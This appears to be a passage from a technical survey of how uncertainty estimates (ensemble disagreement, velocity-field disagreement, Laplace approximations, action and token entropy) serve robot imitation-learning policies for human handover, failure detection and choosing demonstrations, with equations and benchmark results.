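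A separate classifier could detect the slippery floor from the same features with an AUROC of 0.77, so the encoder had kept the evidence. The predictors did not use the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier camera frames with repeats of the current one, which removed all visible motion, the prediction error barely changed. In the training data the block moved only while something pushed it, so training did not require the predictors to use its motion. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because all of its members would lack the same information. The published model had much more training than their three predictors, but it did not use the motion either. A set of cloned policies should fail in the same way if all of them had learned to ignore a cue.

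### Deciding when a person takes over

Robotics researchers first used these scores to decide who should control a robot while it was still learning. In DAgger, a training method from 2011, the learner acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. This corrects compounding error but can take a half-trained robot into danger. Menda and colleagues first addressed the danger with dropout, in *DropoutDAgger* (2017), and then with an ensemble. EnsembleDAgger, which they presented at a robotics conference in 2019, lets the learner act only if two conditions hold:

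$$\lVert \bar{a} - a_{\text{expert}} \rVert^2 \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

The first limits the discrepancy between the learner's mean action and the expert's. The second limits doubt, the paper's term for the variance across copies. Only doubt could serve as a runtime monitor, because measuring discrepancy requires an expert's action at every step.

The team tested each condition separately on a simulated pendulum, with a learner made of ten networks. They counted a failure when the pendulum reached a state from which the expert could not recover it. Over 30 repetitions of six training rounds, the doubt rule had no failures, while the discrepancy rule had some at both thresholds they tried. The discrepancy rule gave the learner control in unfamiliar states where its action happened to match the expert's. Disagreement among the networks therefore triggered the handover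 in time, although in a system whose state is only two numbers. The experts in these experiments were computer programs, so the paper does not measure human effort.

EnsembleDAgger assumes that experts keep away from danger, which makes unfamiliar states the risky ones. Its authors acknowledge that this breaks down at bottlenecks, where even an expert must pass close to failure. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added a second score for such cases. Their novelty score is the averaged variance from the worked example, computed from five networks. Their risk score is $1 - Q(s, a)$, where a separate network $Q$ estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal, slightly discounted for delay. A person takes over when

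$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta_h \quad \text{or} \quad \text{Risk}(s, a) > \beta_h.$$

The robot resumes control when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. The operator specifies how often the robot may request help, and the algorithm uses that rate to set both thresholds for handing control to the person. For a rate of 1 percent of steps, it sets each at the 99th percentile of the scores in states the robot has already visited.

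Hoque and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated task in which an arm threads a ring over a peg. After training, each method's policy made 100 attempts alone and 20 with a person available:

| Method | Reason for a handover | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Predicted discrepancy | 24% | 85% | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted discrepancy, with a stricter rule for returning control | 48% | 55% | 12.6 |
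| HG-DAgger | The person watches and decides | 57% | 100% | 17.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Low estimated chance of success | 49% | 60% | 2.5 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | Disagreement | 49% | 90% | 9.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Either score | 73% | 100% | 21.3 |

When disagreement alone triggered human help, success rose from 49 to 90 percent, with less than half the human effort of the full method. This is good evidence that the handovers came early enough to matter. A control condition with handovers at random moments would make the evidence stronger, since an expert who performs 10 of about 120 actions may help regardless of timing. Another limitation is that the policies received exact positions rather than camera images.

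In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between interventions. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, and each person intervened 7.9 times and performed 179 actions. With LazyDAgger, the figures were 5.1 tasks, 10.0 interventions and 220 actions. The study didn't test disagreement alone, so the gain may come as much from the risk score. ThriftyDAgger also worked on a real surgical robot that used camera images to route a cable around four pegs. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help, with an average of 1.5 human actions per successful attempt.

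Disagreement can also hand control to another program. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, blended the actions of an ensemble, with mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, with those of a cautious hand-built controller, with mean $\mu_\psi$ and variance $\sigma_\psi^2$:

$$\mu = \frac{\sigma_\psi^2\, \mu_\pi + \sigma_\pi^2\, \mu_\psi}{\sigma_\psi^2 + \sigma_\pi^2}$$

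If the ensemble's variance is four times the controller's, the ensemble's action gets one fifth of the weight in the blend. The ensemble was trained with reinforcement learning in simulation, not on demonstrations. On two routes through a cluttered office, a learned policy alone failed on both. The controller alone took 274 and 277 seconds, and the blend took 135 and 117 seconds.

### Disagreement as a training penalty

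Brantley and colleagues' Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (DRIL) uses the ensemble to train a better policy instead of monitoring a finished one. The learner practices in a simulator and receives a reward of +1 when the variance across the copies is at most $q$, and −1 otherwise. The threshold $q$ is a high quantile of the variances on the demonstrations. Updates based on this reward alternate with ordinary behavior cloning, so the learner imitates the expert and returns to familiar states when it drifts. DRIL beat behavior cloning on most of six Atari games, often by a wide margin, but roughly matched it on most continuous-control tasks. *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (Ford, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) replaced the two-valued reward with a continuous one that averages zero.

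The threshold can stop being informative when the learner and the ensemble represent actions differently. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, applied DRIL to a racing game with camera-like images. All five ensemble members were Gaussian policies, which draw actions from a bell curve that can extend past the limits of the steering and pedals. Some learners were Gaussian too, while others used a Beta distribution, which stays within the limits. The score was

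$$u(s, a) = a^\top \Sigma(s)\, a,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the members' actions and $a$ is the learner's action. The threshold was the 98th percentile on the demonstrations. With Beta learners, the score often stayed below it even after the car had left the track, so the reward was +1 at nearly every step. A runtime monitor with the same threshold would often have raised no alarm.

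The formula may be part of the cause. Halving an action cuts its score to a quarter, so a learner that makes smaller movements gets lower scores even if the members disagree just as much. Petrazzini and Antonelo also blame the uninformative reward for a decline in driving performance during training. With 20 demonstrations from the expert whose actions stayed within the limits, the Beta learner's average score fell from 794 after behavior cloning to 267 at the end of DRIL. But Gaussian learners also declined, in one case from a peak of 802 to 218, so the reward can't be the whole explanation. Larger ensembles didn't stop the decline.

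### When several actions are right

EnsembleDAgger (Menda et al.) explicitly assumes that the expert mostly does one thing in each situation. In the obstacle example, where demonstrators passed at −3 or +3 centimetres, each single-action copy learns roughly the average of the two positions. With ten demonstrations, five on each side, bootstrap sampling shifts this average from copy to copy, with a variance of 0.9. With a thousand demonstrations, the variance drops to 0.009, and the copies agree almost perfectly on an action that hits the obstacle.

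Diffusion and flow policies can produce both good actions, so samples from two copies can differ even when the copies have learned the same thing. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues describe a score called Action-L2, which is the average distance between actions drawn from two copies of a flow policy. Suppose the copies are identical and each passes the obstacle on the left half the time. Half of the pairs then land on opposite sides, 6 centimetres apart, and the score averages 3 centimetres. This may help explain why disagreement among five policies performed poorly in the tests of Lee, Kang and Kuo. A useful score for these policies has to separate differences in what the copies learned from differences in the noise they drew.

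## Estimating what diffusion and flow policies do not know

The simplest fix for Action-L2 is to start both copies of the policy from the same noise. Generative uncertainty (GU), a score originally developed for diffusion models, does this, then fits a Gaussian to the finished action chunks and measures its entropy. But the finished actions can still differ for harmless reasons. In the obstacle example, suppose one copy passes on the left 50 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. A flow that generates a single number preserves the order of the noise values, so the first copy passes on the left when the noise is below 0, and the second when it is below 0.10. If the noise is 0.05, the copies pass on opposite sides, 6 centimetres apart, although their overall behaviour is almost identical.

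### Comparing velocity fields

Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which Römer, Seeliger and colleagues proposed in 2026, compares the functions that generate the actions instead of the actions themselves. Its derivation starts from mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy. Let $p_i$ be the distribution over action chunks that copy $i$ produces for the current observation, and $\bar p$ the average of the $M$ distributions. Mutual information is approximately the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from each copy to that average. The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the mean of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The divergence from an average of distributions is never more than the average of the separate divergences, so

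$$I \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p_j).$$

Calculating the terms on the right directly requires the probability of each chunk, which is very expensive to obtain from a flow. The paper instead follows the divergence through the generation process. Let $D(s)$ be the KL divergence between the two copies' noisy chunks at generation time $s$. Both copies start from the same noise distribution, so $D(0) = 0$, and the final divergence is the sum of all the growth in between. The rate of growth is

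$$\frac{dD}{ds} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{1,s}}\big[(v_1 - v_2) \cdot (\nabla \log p_{1,s} - \nabla \log p_{2,s})\big].$$

The gradients are awkward to compute, but for flows trained on straight blends of noise and data, the velocity field determines them: $\nabla \log p_s(x) = (s\,v(x) - x)/(1-s)$. Subtracting one copy's gradient from the other's cancels $x$ and leaves $\frac{s}{1-s}(v_1 - v_2)$. The divergence is therefore a weighted squared difference of velocity fields:

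$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{1,s}} \lVert v_1(x,s) - v_2(x,s) \rVert^2 \, ds.$$

With two copies, the monitor generates a few chunks with the first copy and evaluates both velocity fields at every intermediate point $x^{(1)}_s$. It then does the same along the second copy's paths, $x^{(2)}_s$. For generation steps of size $\delta$, the score is

$$u = \frac{\delta}{2} \sum_{s} \frac{s}{1-s} \Big( \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2_{x^{(1)}_s} + \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2_{x^{(2)}_s} \Big),$$

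averaged over the chunks. The identity is exact for ideal velocity fields and smooth distributions, and trained networks satisfy it only approximately.

Suppose one copy has learned to move a gripper sideways by about 2 centimetres and the other by about 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. For perfectly trained networks, the velocities differ by $2(1-s)/((1-s)^2 + s^2)$ at every value of $x$. Four steps of 0.25 give:

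| $s$ | Weight $s/(1-s)$ | Velocity difference | Weighted square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.92 |

The last column adds up to 7.84, so the score is 0.25 × 7.84 = 1.96. The exact divergence between these two bell curves is 2.

If both copies pass the obstacle on each side half the time, their velocity fields are the same and the score is 0, whereas Action-L2 averages 3 centimetres. If one copy always goes to −3 and the other always to +3, the score with four steps is about 473. The exact divergence is infinite here, so smaller steps would raise the score further. The score therefore has no natural scale, and a threshold is valid only for scores computed with the same step size.

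Training a large policy twice from scratch would take too much compute, so Römer, Seeliger and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained model twice on the same data in different orders. This assumes that two closely related copies will still diverge where demonstrations are missing. An error that both copies inherited from pretraining would not show up in the score.

### Does the score track success?

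The team first tested whether VFD is higher on tasks that a policy does badly. They used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long household tasks in simulation, also called LIBERO-10. The policies were SmolVLA, a larger VLA called X-VLA, and FastWAM, a model with 6 billion parameters built on a video generator. For each task they averaged the score over starting scenes and compared it with the success rate, using Spearman's rank correlation. The signs below are reversed, so 1 means that success always falls as uncertainty rises:

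| Policy | VFD | GU | Action-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| X-VLA | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| FastWAM | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.12 |

DECU, an earlier ensemble score for diffusion models, reached only 0.03 on FastWAM. It compares velocities at a single late moment, $s = 0.995$, and converts the squared differences $D_{ij}$ into

$$u_{\text{DECU}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j e^{-D_{ij}}\Big),$$

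which cannot exceed $\log M$. For two copies the ceiling is 0.69, and a velocity difference of 2 already gives 0.675. DECU therefore barely distinguishes a large disagreement from an enormous one.

The correlations for VFD are weaker evidence than they look. The initial training data included demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks, so a score could do well just by recognizing which tasks the policy had seen. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that evaluation on LIBERO-10 mainly rewards this kind of recognition. This evaluation provides little information about which attempts at the same task will fail, partly because the outcome varies so much when the policy repeats an attempt from the same start.

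### Detecting failures during a rollout

Failure detection is a more direct test, which Römer, Seeliger and colleagues ran on PushT, LIBERO-Plus and a real robot arm. LIBERO-Plus alters the LIBERO scenes, for example by moving the camera or changing the lighting. The real arm put a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls, and placed a Lego brick in a drawer before closing it, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. They set the detection thresholds using 20 successful rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on the robot.

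Averaged over the three settings, VFD had a balanced accuracy of 72 percent, 8 points above logpZO, the best of the other detectors. Most of the advantage came from fewer false alarms. VFD left 81 percent of successful rollouts unflagged, compared with 58 percent for logpZO and 54 percent for random network distillation, the two detectors of unfamiliar observations. The results for VFD and logpZO in the altered scenes were:

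| Setting | Score | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | VFD | 92% | 34% | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| LIBERO-Plus | logpZO | 99% | 63% | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Real robot | VFD | 60% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Real robot | logpZO | 90% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.14 |

VFD's alarms came much later. On the real robot, its first alarm came about halfway through the longest rollout on average, and logpZO had better timestep-wise accuracy, 0.64 against 0.58. Some of logpZO's lead probably comes from detecting the unfamiliar objects, which were in view from the start, rather than from predicting failure, since it also flagged half of the successes. Still, an alarm at the halfway point may come after the robot has dropped the bowl, and the detection time doesn't show whether it did. VFD also missed many failures, catching only 30 percent on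 the drawer task and 38 percent on PushT, where nothing in the scene was new.

The extra computation is modest. SmolVLA took 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk on the robot's graphics card, and the team measured how much each version of the score added:

| Second opinion | Generation times compared | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three more trained copies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
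| One more trained copy | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| One more trained copy | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| One more trained copy | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| Same policy with noisy weights | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

The versions that need the least compute compare velocities only at $s = 0.8$, when the chunk contains little noise. Dropping the late comparisons hurt accuracy more than dropping the early ones. Using four copies instead of two raised accuracy by 5 points here, although it had made little difference to the rank correlations on LIBERO-Long.

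### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should also help to decide what to demonstrate next. SAVE, the data-collection method in the same paper, averages the VFD scores of each task's candidate starting scenes to get a task score $U_k$. It then samples tasks with probability proportional to $U_k^\tau$ and asks an expert for a demonstration from the most uncertain scene in the chosen task. With $\tau = 0$ every task is equally likely, and larger values favor uncertain tasks more. The policies train on the new demonstrations mixed with old data, and the cycle repeats.

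For SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long, success over the last three of 15 rounds averaged 66.1 percent with VFD, 61.0 percent with GU, and 52.6 percent with random selection. VFD needed about half as many demonstrations as random selection to reach the same success rate. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right tasks. Choosing tasks uniformly lowered success by 11.1 points, while choosing starting scenes at random lowered it by 3.4. On PushT, where ten repetitions were feasible, VFD beat GU in nine of them.

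On the real robot, average success after 150 demonstrations was 47 percent, against 39 percent for random selection, the next-best method. With only 30 rollouts per evaluation, chance may explain part of that gap. SAVE gives fairly good evidence that VFD measures what a policy does not know, but a score that is useful between training rounds may still react too slowly during a rollout.

### Disturbing the weights of one policy

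The method in the last row of the cost table needs no second training run. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues copied the policy and added random noise to its weights, scaled to the spread of the values in each weight matrix. They drew the noise once and used it for every rollout. The idea is that if the training data determine the right action, a slightly altered network should still produce it. Balanced accuracy was at most 0.62 when they added noise only to the part that generates actions, so the part that processes images and language also needed noise. Too much noise in that second part lowered accuracy to below 0.46.

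Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed a similar method called perturbation-based failure detection (PFD). It changes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs to

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}} A B^\top,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are tall, narrow matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each. Storing them takes far less memory than storing noise for every weight. The monitor runs the original policy and four altered versions from the same starting noise, and averages the variance of their actions over the whole chunk. Only the original policy's actions go to the robot.

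PFD compares finished actions, so near a fork, a tiny shift in the boundary between left and right can still change its score. But it worked well on LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark of altered LIBERO scenes. Over 6,000 rollouts of π0.5, a flow-based VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, its AUROC averaged 0.866 and its balanced accuracy 0.760. Varying the starting noise with the weights fixed gave 0.814 and 0.712. In one failure, the policy grasped a bowl and put it where the plate had been during training, and the score crossed the threshold before the task failed. On average, however, PFD's first alarm came 56 percent of the way through the rollout, later than with varied starting noise, which averaged 49 percent.

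Lee and Har call PFD training-free, but the noise strength $\sigma$ needs tuning on labelled failures. The best value was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.1 on their real robot, where raising it to 0.3 reduced AUROC to 0.40, worse than chance. They chose the real-robot setting using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts. In the final test, the robot had to put a black cup in a box after training with a green one. Random network distillation achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.908, against 0.825 for PFD. Random network distillation detects novelty, which may have been a good guide to failure in a test with one task and one changed object.

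### Laplace approximations and Coherent Moment Propagation

A Laplace approximation uses the training loss to estimate how far each weight could plausibly move, whereas random noise treats most directions in weight space alike. The approximation places a Gaussian around the trained weights, wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss and narrow where the loss rises steeply. For large policies, researchers usually fit it only to the last layer, which assumes that all the relevant uncertainty is in that layer. Networks drawn from this Gaussian can replace the separately trained copies in VFD, GU or DECU.

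Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues track how weight uncertainty spreads through the generation steps, which avoids drawing many networks. BayesDiff (2024) also did this for diffusion models, but its estimate shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows because it assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose that the uncertain weights give the velocity an error with variance 1 at each of $T$ steps of size $1/T$, and ignore any feedback from the chunk to the velocity. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a variance of $T \times (1/T)^2 = 1/T$, or 0.1 for 10 steps and 0.01 for 100. An actual network keeps the same weights throughout, so the same error recurs at each step and the variance stays at 1.

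Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP), the team's own method, corrects this by tracking two matrices: the covariance $P_i$ of the partly generated chunk and the covariance $C_i$ between that chunk and the weights. With $A_i = I + \delta\,\partial v/\partial x$, $B_i = \delta\,\partial v/\partial\theta$ and the Laplace covariance $\Sigma_\theta$, each step computes

$$C_{i+1} = A_i C_i + B_i \Sigma_\theta,$$
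$$P_{i+1} = A_i P_i A_i^\top + A_i C_i B_i^\top + B_i C_i^\top A_i^\top + B_i \Sigma_\theta B_i^\top.$$

Both matrices start at zero. Holding $C_i$ at zero throughout brings back the collapse. The failure-detection score is the total variance of the chunk's summed actions. One version, CoMP-EKF, computes the derivatives in $A_i$ exactly. The more successful version, CoMP-UKF, estimates their effect by passing a set of test points through the network.

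On three tasks from robomimic, a simulated manipulation benchmark, BayesDiff recovered between 6 and 23 percent of the variance among 6,000 networks drawn from the same Laplace approximation. CoMP came within 0.2 percent of that variance. This confirms that CoMP correctly computes the variance implied by the Laplace approximation, but it doesn't test how well the approximation describes the policy's uncertainty.

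Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues then compared the scores as failure detectors on robomimic and on nine tasks from LIBERO-90, using π0.5 for the latter. The balanced accuracies were:

| Score | Source of variation | Robomimic | LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | Two trained policies | 0.831 | Not tested |
| DECU | Two trained policies | 0.825 | Not tested |
| CoMP-UKF | Last-layer Laplace | 0.770 | 0.783 |
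| VFD | Last-layer Laplace | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| GU | Last-layer Laplace | 0.738 | 0.770 |
| DECU | Last-layer Laplace | 0.752 | 0.591 |
| BayesDiff | Last-layer Laplace | 0.652 | 0.633 |

Using two trained policies beat every single-policy method on robomimic by about 6 points, so the single-policy approximations lose some performance. Feeding the policy's observation embeddings into the last layer raised CoMP-UKF to 0.794 on LIBERO-90 but lowered VFD with Laplace draws to 0.613. The same extension helped with data selection. Over a range of budgets, demonstrations chosen by CoMP-UKF improved success by 3.5 points more than random ones, a larger gain than two-policy VFD achieved.

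DECU performed strongly with two trained policies, but its correlation on FastWAM was near zero. This may be partly because DECU has a maximum value, which disagreement summed over a large policy's action chunk can reach in almost every scene. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found that DECU stayed at that maximum when they varied the instructions given to π0.5.

The two teams also disagree about whether fitting a Laplace approximation takes less time than training a second copy of the policy. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues needed about 5 hours to fit one to SmolVLA and 30 minutes to fine-tune a second copy, which also gave much better rank correlations. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues needed 1.8 hours for the fit and 6.5 for a second copy. The first team fitted the approximation to all the selected training episodes and counted only a short round of 4,000 training steps for the copy, while the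 second used 30,000 frames and counted the full 30,000 steps. Laplace fitting therefore saves time only for someone who doesn't already have a second copy to update.

CoMP-UKF is slow at runtime, taking 1.85 seconds per decision for π0.5 and 3.38 seconds for SmolVLA, which predicts longer chunks. In VFD's real-robot tests, the robot executed one second of motion before replanning, so it would have to wait for a score this slow or act before the score arrived. CoMP is currently better suited to choosing demonstrations than to raising alarms at runtime.

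### Measuring coverage, or just the bend in the path

Keller and colleagues leave out the velocity field and ask how well the training data cover the current observation. Let $z$ be its embedding, $Z$ the stored embeddings of training observations, and $k$ a similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 with distance. Their score is the variance of a Gaussian process:

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z, Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\, k(Z, z),$$

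where $K$ holds the similarities among the stored embeddings and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single stored embedding, the score is nearly 0 for an identical observation, about 0.75 when the similarity is 0.5, and close to 1 far away. The method needs one trained policy and no failures, but it assumes that the policy's embeddings keep familiar and unfamiliar scenes apart.

With SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, this score was competitive with scores from two policies at predicting which tasks would go badly, selecting demonstrations, and deciding which starting scenes to hand to a stronger policy. It was also up to 50 times faster to compute. The result suggests that simpler methods can match VFD at choosing demonstrations. It doesn't contradict VFD's lower false-alarm rate during rollouts, because these decisions were about starting scenes.

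Even cheaper is the score in Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, which reuses the velocities $v_0, \dots, v_{T-1}$ that the policy computes anyway when it generates a chunk:

$$\text{accel} = \frac{T \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert v_t - v_{t-1} \rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert v_t \rVert}.$$

If only one action is possible, an ideal flow moves toward it in a straight line at constant speed and the score is 0. Uncertainty about the action bends the path or changes its speed. Rao and colleagues report that the score matched or beat failure detectors that need more computation in several settings. However, it measures the total spread of the actions, including variety among valid actions. For the obstacle path that began at noise of 0.50, the four velocities were −0.50, 1.35, 4.57 and 4.58. These give a score of 1.85, even though the policy is perfectly trained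 and both of its options are good. Two perfectly trained copies would have a VFD of 0 in the same situation.

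## The spread of actions sampled from one policy

A monitor can also estimate uncertainty from a single trained policy without changing its weights. Diffusion and flow policies turn each noise sample into a different action chunk, so the monitor can sample a batch of chunks for the current observation and measure how much they differ. The robot executes only one of them. If the policy has learned what to do, the chunks should be similar or fall into a few distinct groups.

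### Variance and entropy

The simplest measure is the sample variance. For $B$ sampled chunks $A^{(1)}, \dots, A^{(B)}$ with mean $\bar{A}$, the total variance is

$$s_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \lVert A^{(j)} - \bar{A} \rVert^2.$$

Variance grows with the distance between samples, so it is misleading when several distinct actions are good. Suppose a gripper can move sideways between −5 and +5 centimetres. If half of the samples are at −5 and half at +5, the standard deviation is 5 centimetres. If the samples are spread evenly over the range, it is only about 2.9 centimetres. Yet the even spread is more worrying because it shows no definite plan, whereas the split samples could be two ways around an obstacle.

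Entropy ranks the two cases correctly. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in bin $c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for the split samples and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for the even ones. Moving the two groups from ±5 to ±2 centimetres would greatly reduce the variance but not change the entropy.

Variance still has some value as a failure signal. *SAFE* computed it from ten samples per plan, and its AUROC averaged 0.71 both on tasks the other detectors had trained on and on new ones. Most of the signal came from variance in the gripper's open-or-close command, which scored 0.71 alone, against 0.62 for variance in the arm's movement through space. For π0, an earlier version of π0.5, the variance in movement was close to chance on LIBERO, and the useful information was whether the samples agreed about when to grasp or let go.

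### Action-chunk entropy

Action-chunk entropy (ACE), which Römer, Kobras and colleagues proposed, applies the binning idea to chunks. A chunk of 16 positions in space contains 48 numbers, and dividing each one into ten bins would create $10^{48}$ cells, far too many for any batch of samples to fill. ACE therefore calculates a separate entropy for each step of the chunk and adds them up:

1. Before deployment, the monitor finds the range $R_d$ of each coordinate $d$ of the gripper's position in successful rollouts. It sets the cell width to $\alpha R_d$, where $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1.
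2. At runtime, the policy generates $B$ chunks of $H$ actions. For each step $i$, the monitor divides the region that the samples cover into cells of about that width and counts the samples $n_c^i$ in each cell $c$.
3. It computes the entropy of each step in bits and adds up the results:

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \sum_c \frac{n_c^i}{B} \log_2 \frac{n_c^i}{B}.$$

With 32 samples of 8 steps each, the score is 0 if all the samples share one cell at every step, 8 if they split evenly between two cells at every step, and 24 if they split evenly among eight. Fixing the cell width in advance matters because cells scaled to the spread of each batch would give a tight cluster the same score as a scattered one.

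ACE sums the entropy of each step separately, so it ignores correlations between steps. Suppose one policy picks left or right at random and keeps to that side for all 8 steps, while another picks a side at random at every step. Both have 1 bit of entropy per step, so both score 8, although the entropy of the whole chunk is 1 bit for the first policy and 8 bits for the second. ACE therefore cannot distinguish a choice between two good plans from jitter.

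ACE sets the cell width for each coordinate separately but counts samples in three-dimensional cells, so a correlation between moving left and moving up still lowers the score. However, ACE leaves out the gripper command, which provided most of the signal in *SAFE*'s variance tests. A policy whose samples vary in when they close the gripper could therefore have a low ACE score. Römer, Kobras and colleagues also tried including the gripper's orientation, but this did not improve the results.

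The team used 30 to 256 samples per plan, depending on the task. Small batches underestimate entropy, because by chance some cells receive several samples and others none. Ten samples from a uniform distribution over ten cells give an average estimate of 2.6 bits, compared with a true value of 3.3. Small policies can generate a large batch in parallel, but this is harder for a VLA. *SAFE* found that, on one graphics card, generating ten samples with π0 took 1.5 times as long as generating one. The ratio was 2.2 for π0-FAST, a version that generates actions as tokens.

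Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested ACE on five tasks, where it flagged 92 percent of failures and 44 percent of successes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74, higher than that of the three novelty detectors, and its mean detection time was 0.25. In the rope-folding task, it detected every failure, after an average of 13 percent of the maximum rollout length, but also flagged 36 percent of successes.

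These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on the same tasks. For ACE, the best window covered 45 plans, more than the longest PushT rollout contains. A sum over that many plans responds mostly to lasting uncertainty, so a brief choice at a fork has little effect on it. Because ACE still flagged many successful rollouts, the team's combined monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations are also unfamiliar.

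Results on VLAs are weaker. With ten samples per plan, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* measured balanced accuracies of 0.59 to 0.67 for ACE on three VLAs. Cluster entropy, which groups similar sampled actions and takes the entropy of the groups, had balanced accuracies of 0.53 to 0.73. The small batches may explain part of the drop from the original results.

### Token entropy

Autoregressive VLAs generate an action as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. In OpenVLA, an openly available model of this kind, each token represents one dimension of the action, as *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) describes. The network outputs a probability $p_{i,k}$ for every possible value $k$ of token $i$, so the monitor can calculate the entropy directly, with no repeated sampling:

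$$H_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k} \log p_{i,k}.$$

The failure score is the average or the maximum over the action's tokens. Some monitors use the negative log-probability of the chosen tokens instead. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) also uses DeepGini, a measure from software testing equal to $1 - \sum_k p_{i,k}^2$.

These scores take almost no extra compute, but they have predicted failures poorly. For OpenVLA, *SAFE* found AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.54 for four token scores, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* found balanced accuracies of 0.49 to 0.53, all close to chance. On π0-FAST, the AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

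One likely reason is that token entropy ignores the distance between values. An even split between two neighboring values, which may be a millimetre apart, has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does an even split between hard left and hard right. Entropy has a different problem with π0-FAST, whose tokens encode the frequencies that make up a whole chunk. One uncertain token may change the overall sweep of the arm, while another may change only a slight wobble.

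*INSIGHT* (2025) uses token uncertainty to decide when a VLA should ask for help. It draws on a method that tries to separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge by treating the raw scores behind the probabilities as amounts of evidence. Strong evidence for two tokens suggests two good actions, while weak evidence for every token suggests that the model lacks knowledge. But adding the same constant to every raw score changes neither the probabilities nor the usual training loss, so ordinary training does little to make the total evidence meaningful.

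Behavior cloning fits action probabilities only to recorded actions, so training them to reflect task success may work better. *CalVLA* (2026) trains a VLA's action confidence on task outcomes. The trained confidence distinguished failures from successes better than several scores from unmodified models, but average task success fell. *CalVLA* does not establish whether the method beats a simple linear readout.

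### The bend in one generation path

For flow policies, the acceleration score of Rao and colleagues replaces the batch with the single path that the policy computes anyway. An ideal velocity field is $v = (m - x)/(1 - s)$, where $m$ is the expected end point given the current value $x$. Since $x$ changes at rate $v$ along the path, the velocity changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{ds} = \frac{m' - v}{1 - s} + \frac{m - x}{(1-s)^2} = \frac{m'}{1 - s},$$

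where $m'$ is the rate at which the expected end point moves. The path therefore bends or changes speed only while $m$ is moving. In the obstacle example, this happened while the policy was settling on the right-hand side. Once $m$ had reached 3.00, the velocity hardly changed.

The velocity field also determines the full covariance of the possible end points:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1 \mid x_s = x) = \frac{(1-s)^3}{s}\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x} + \frac{I}{1-s}\right).$$

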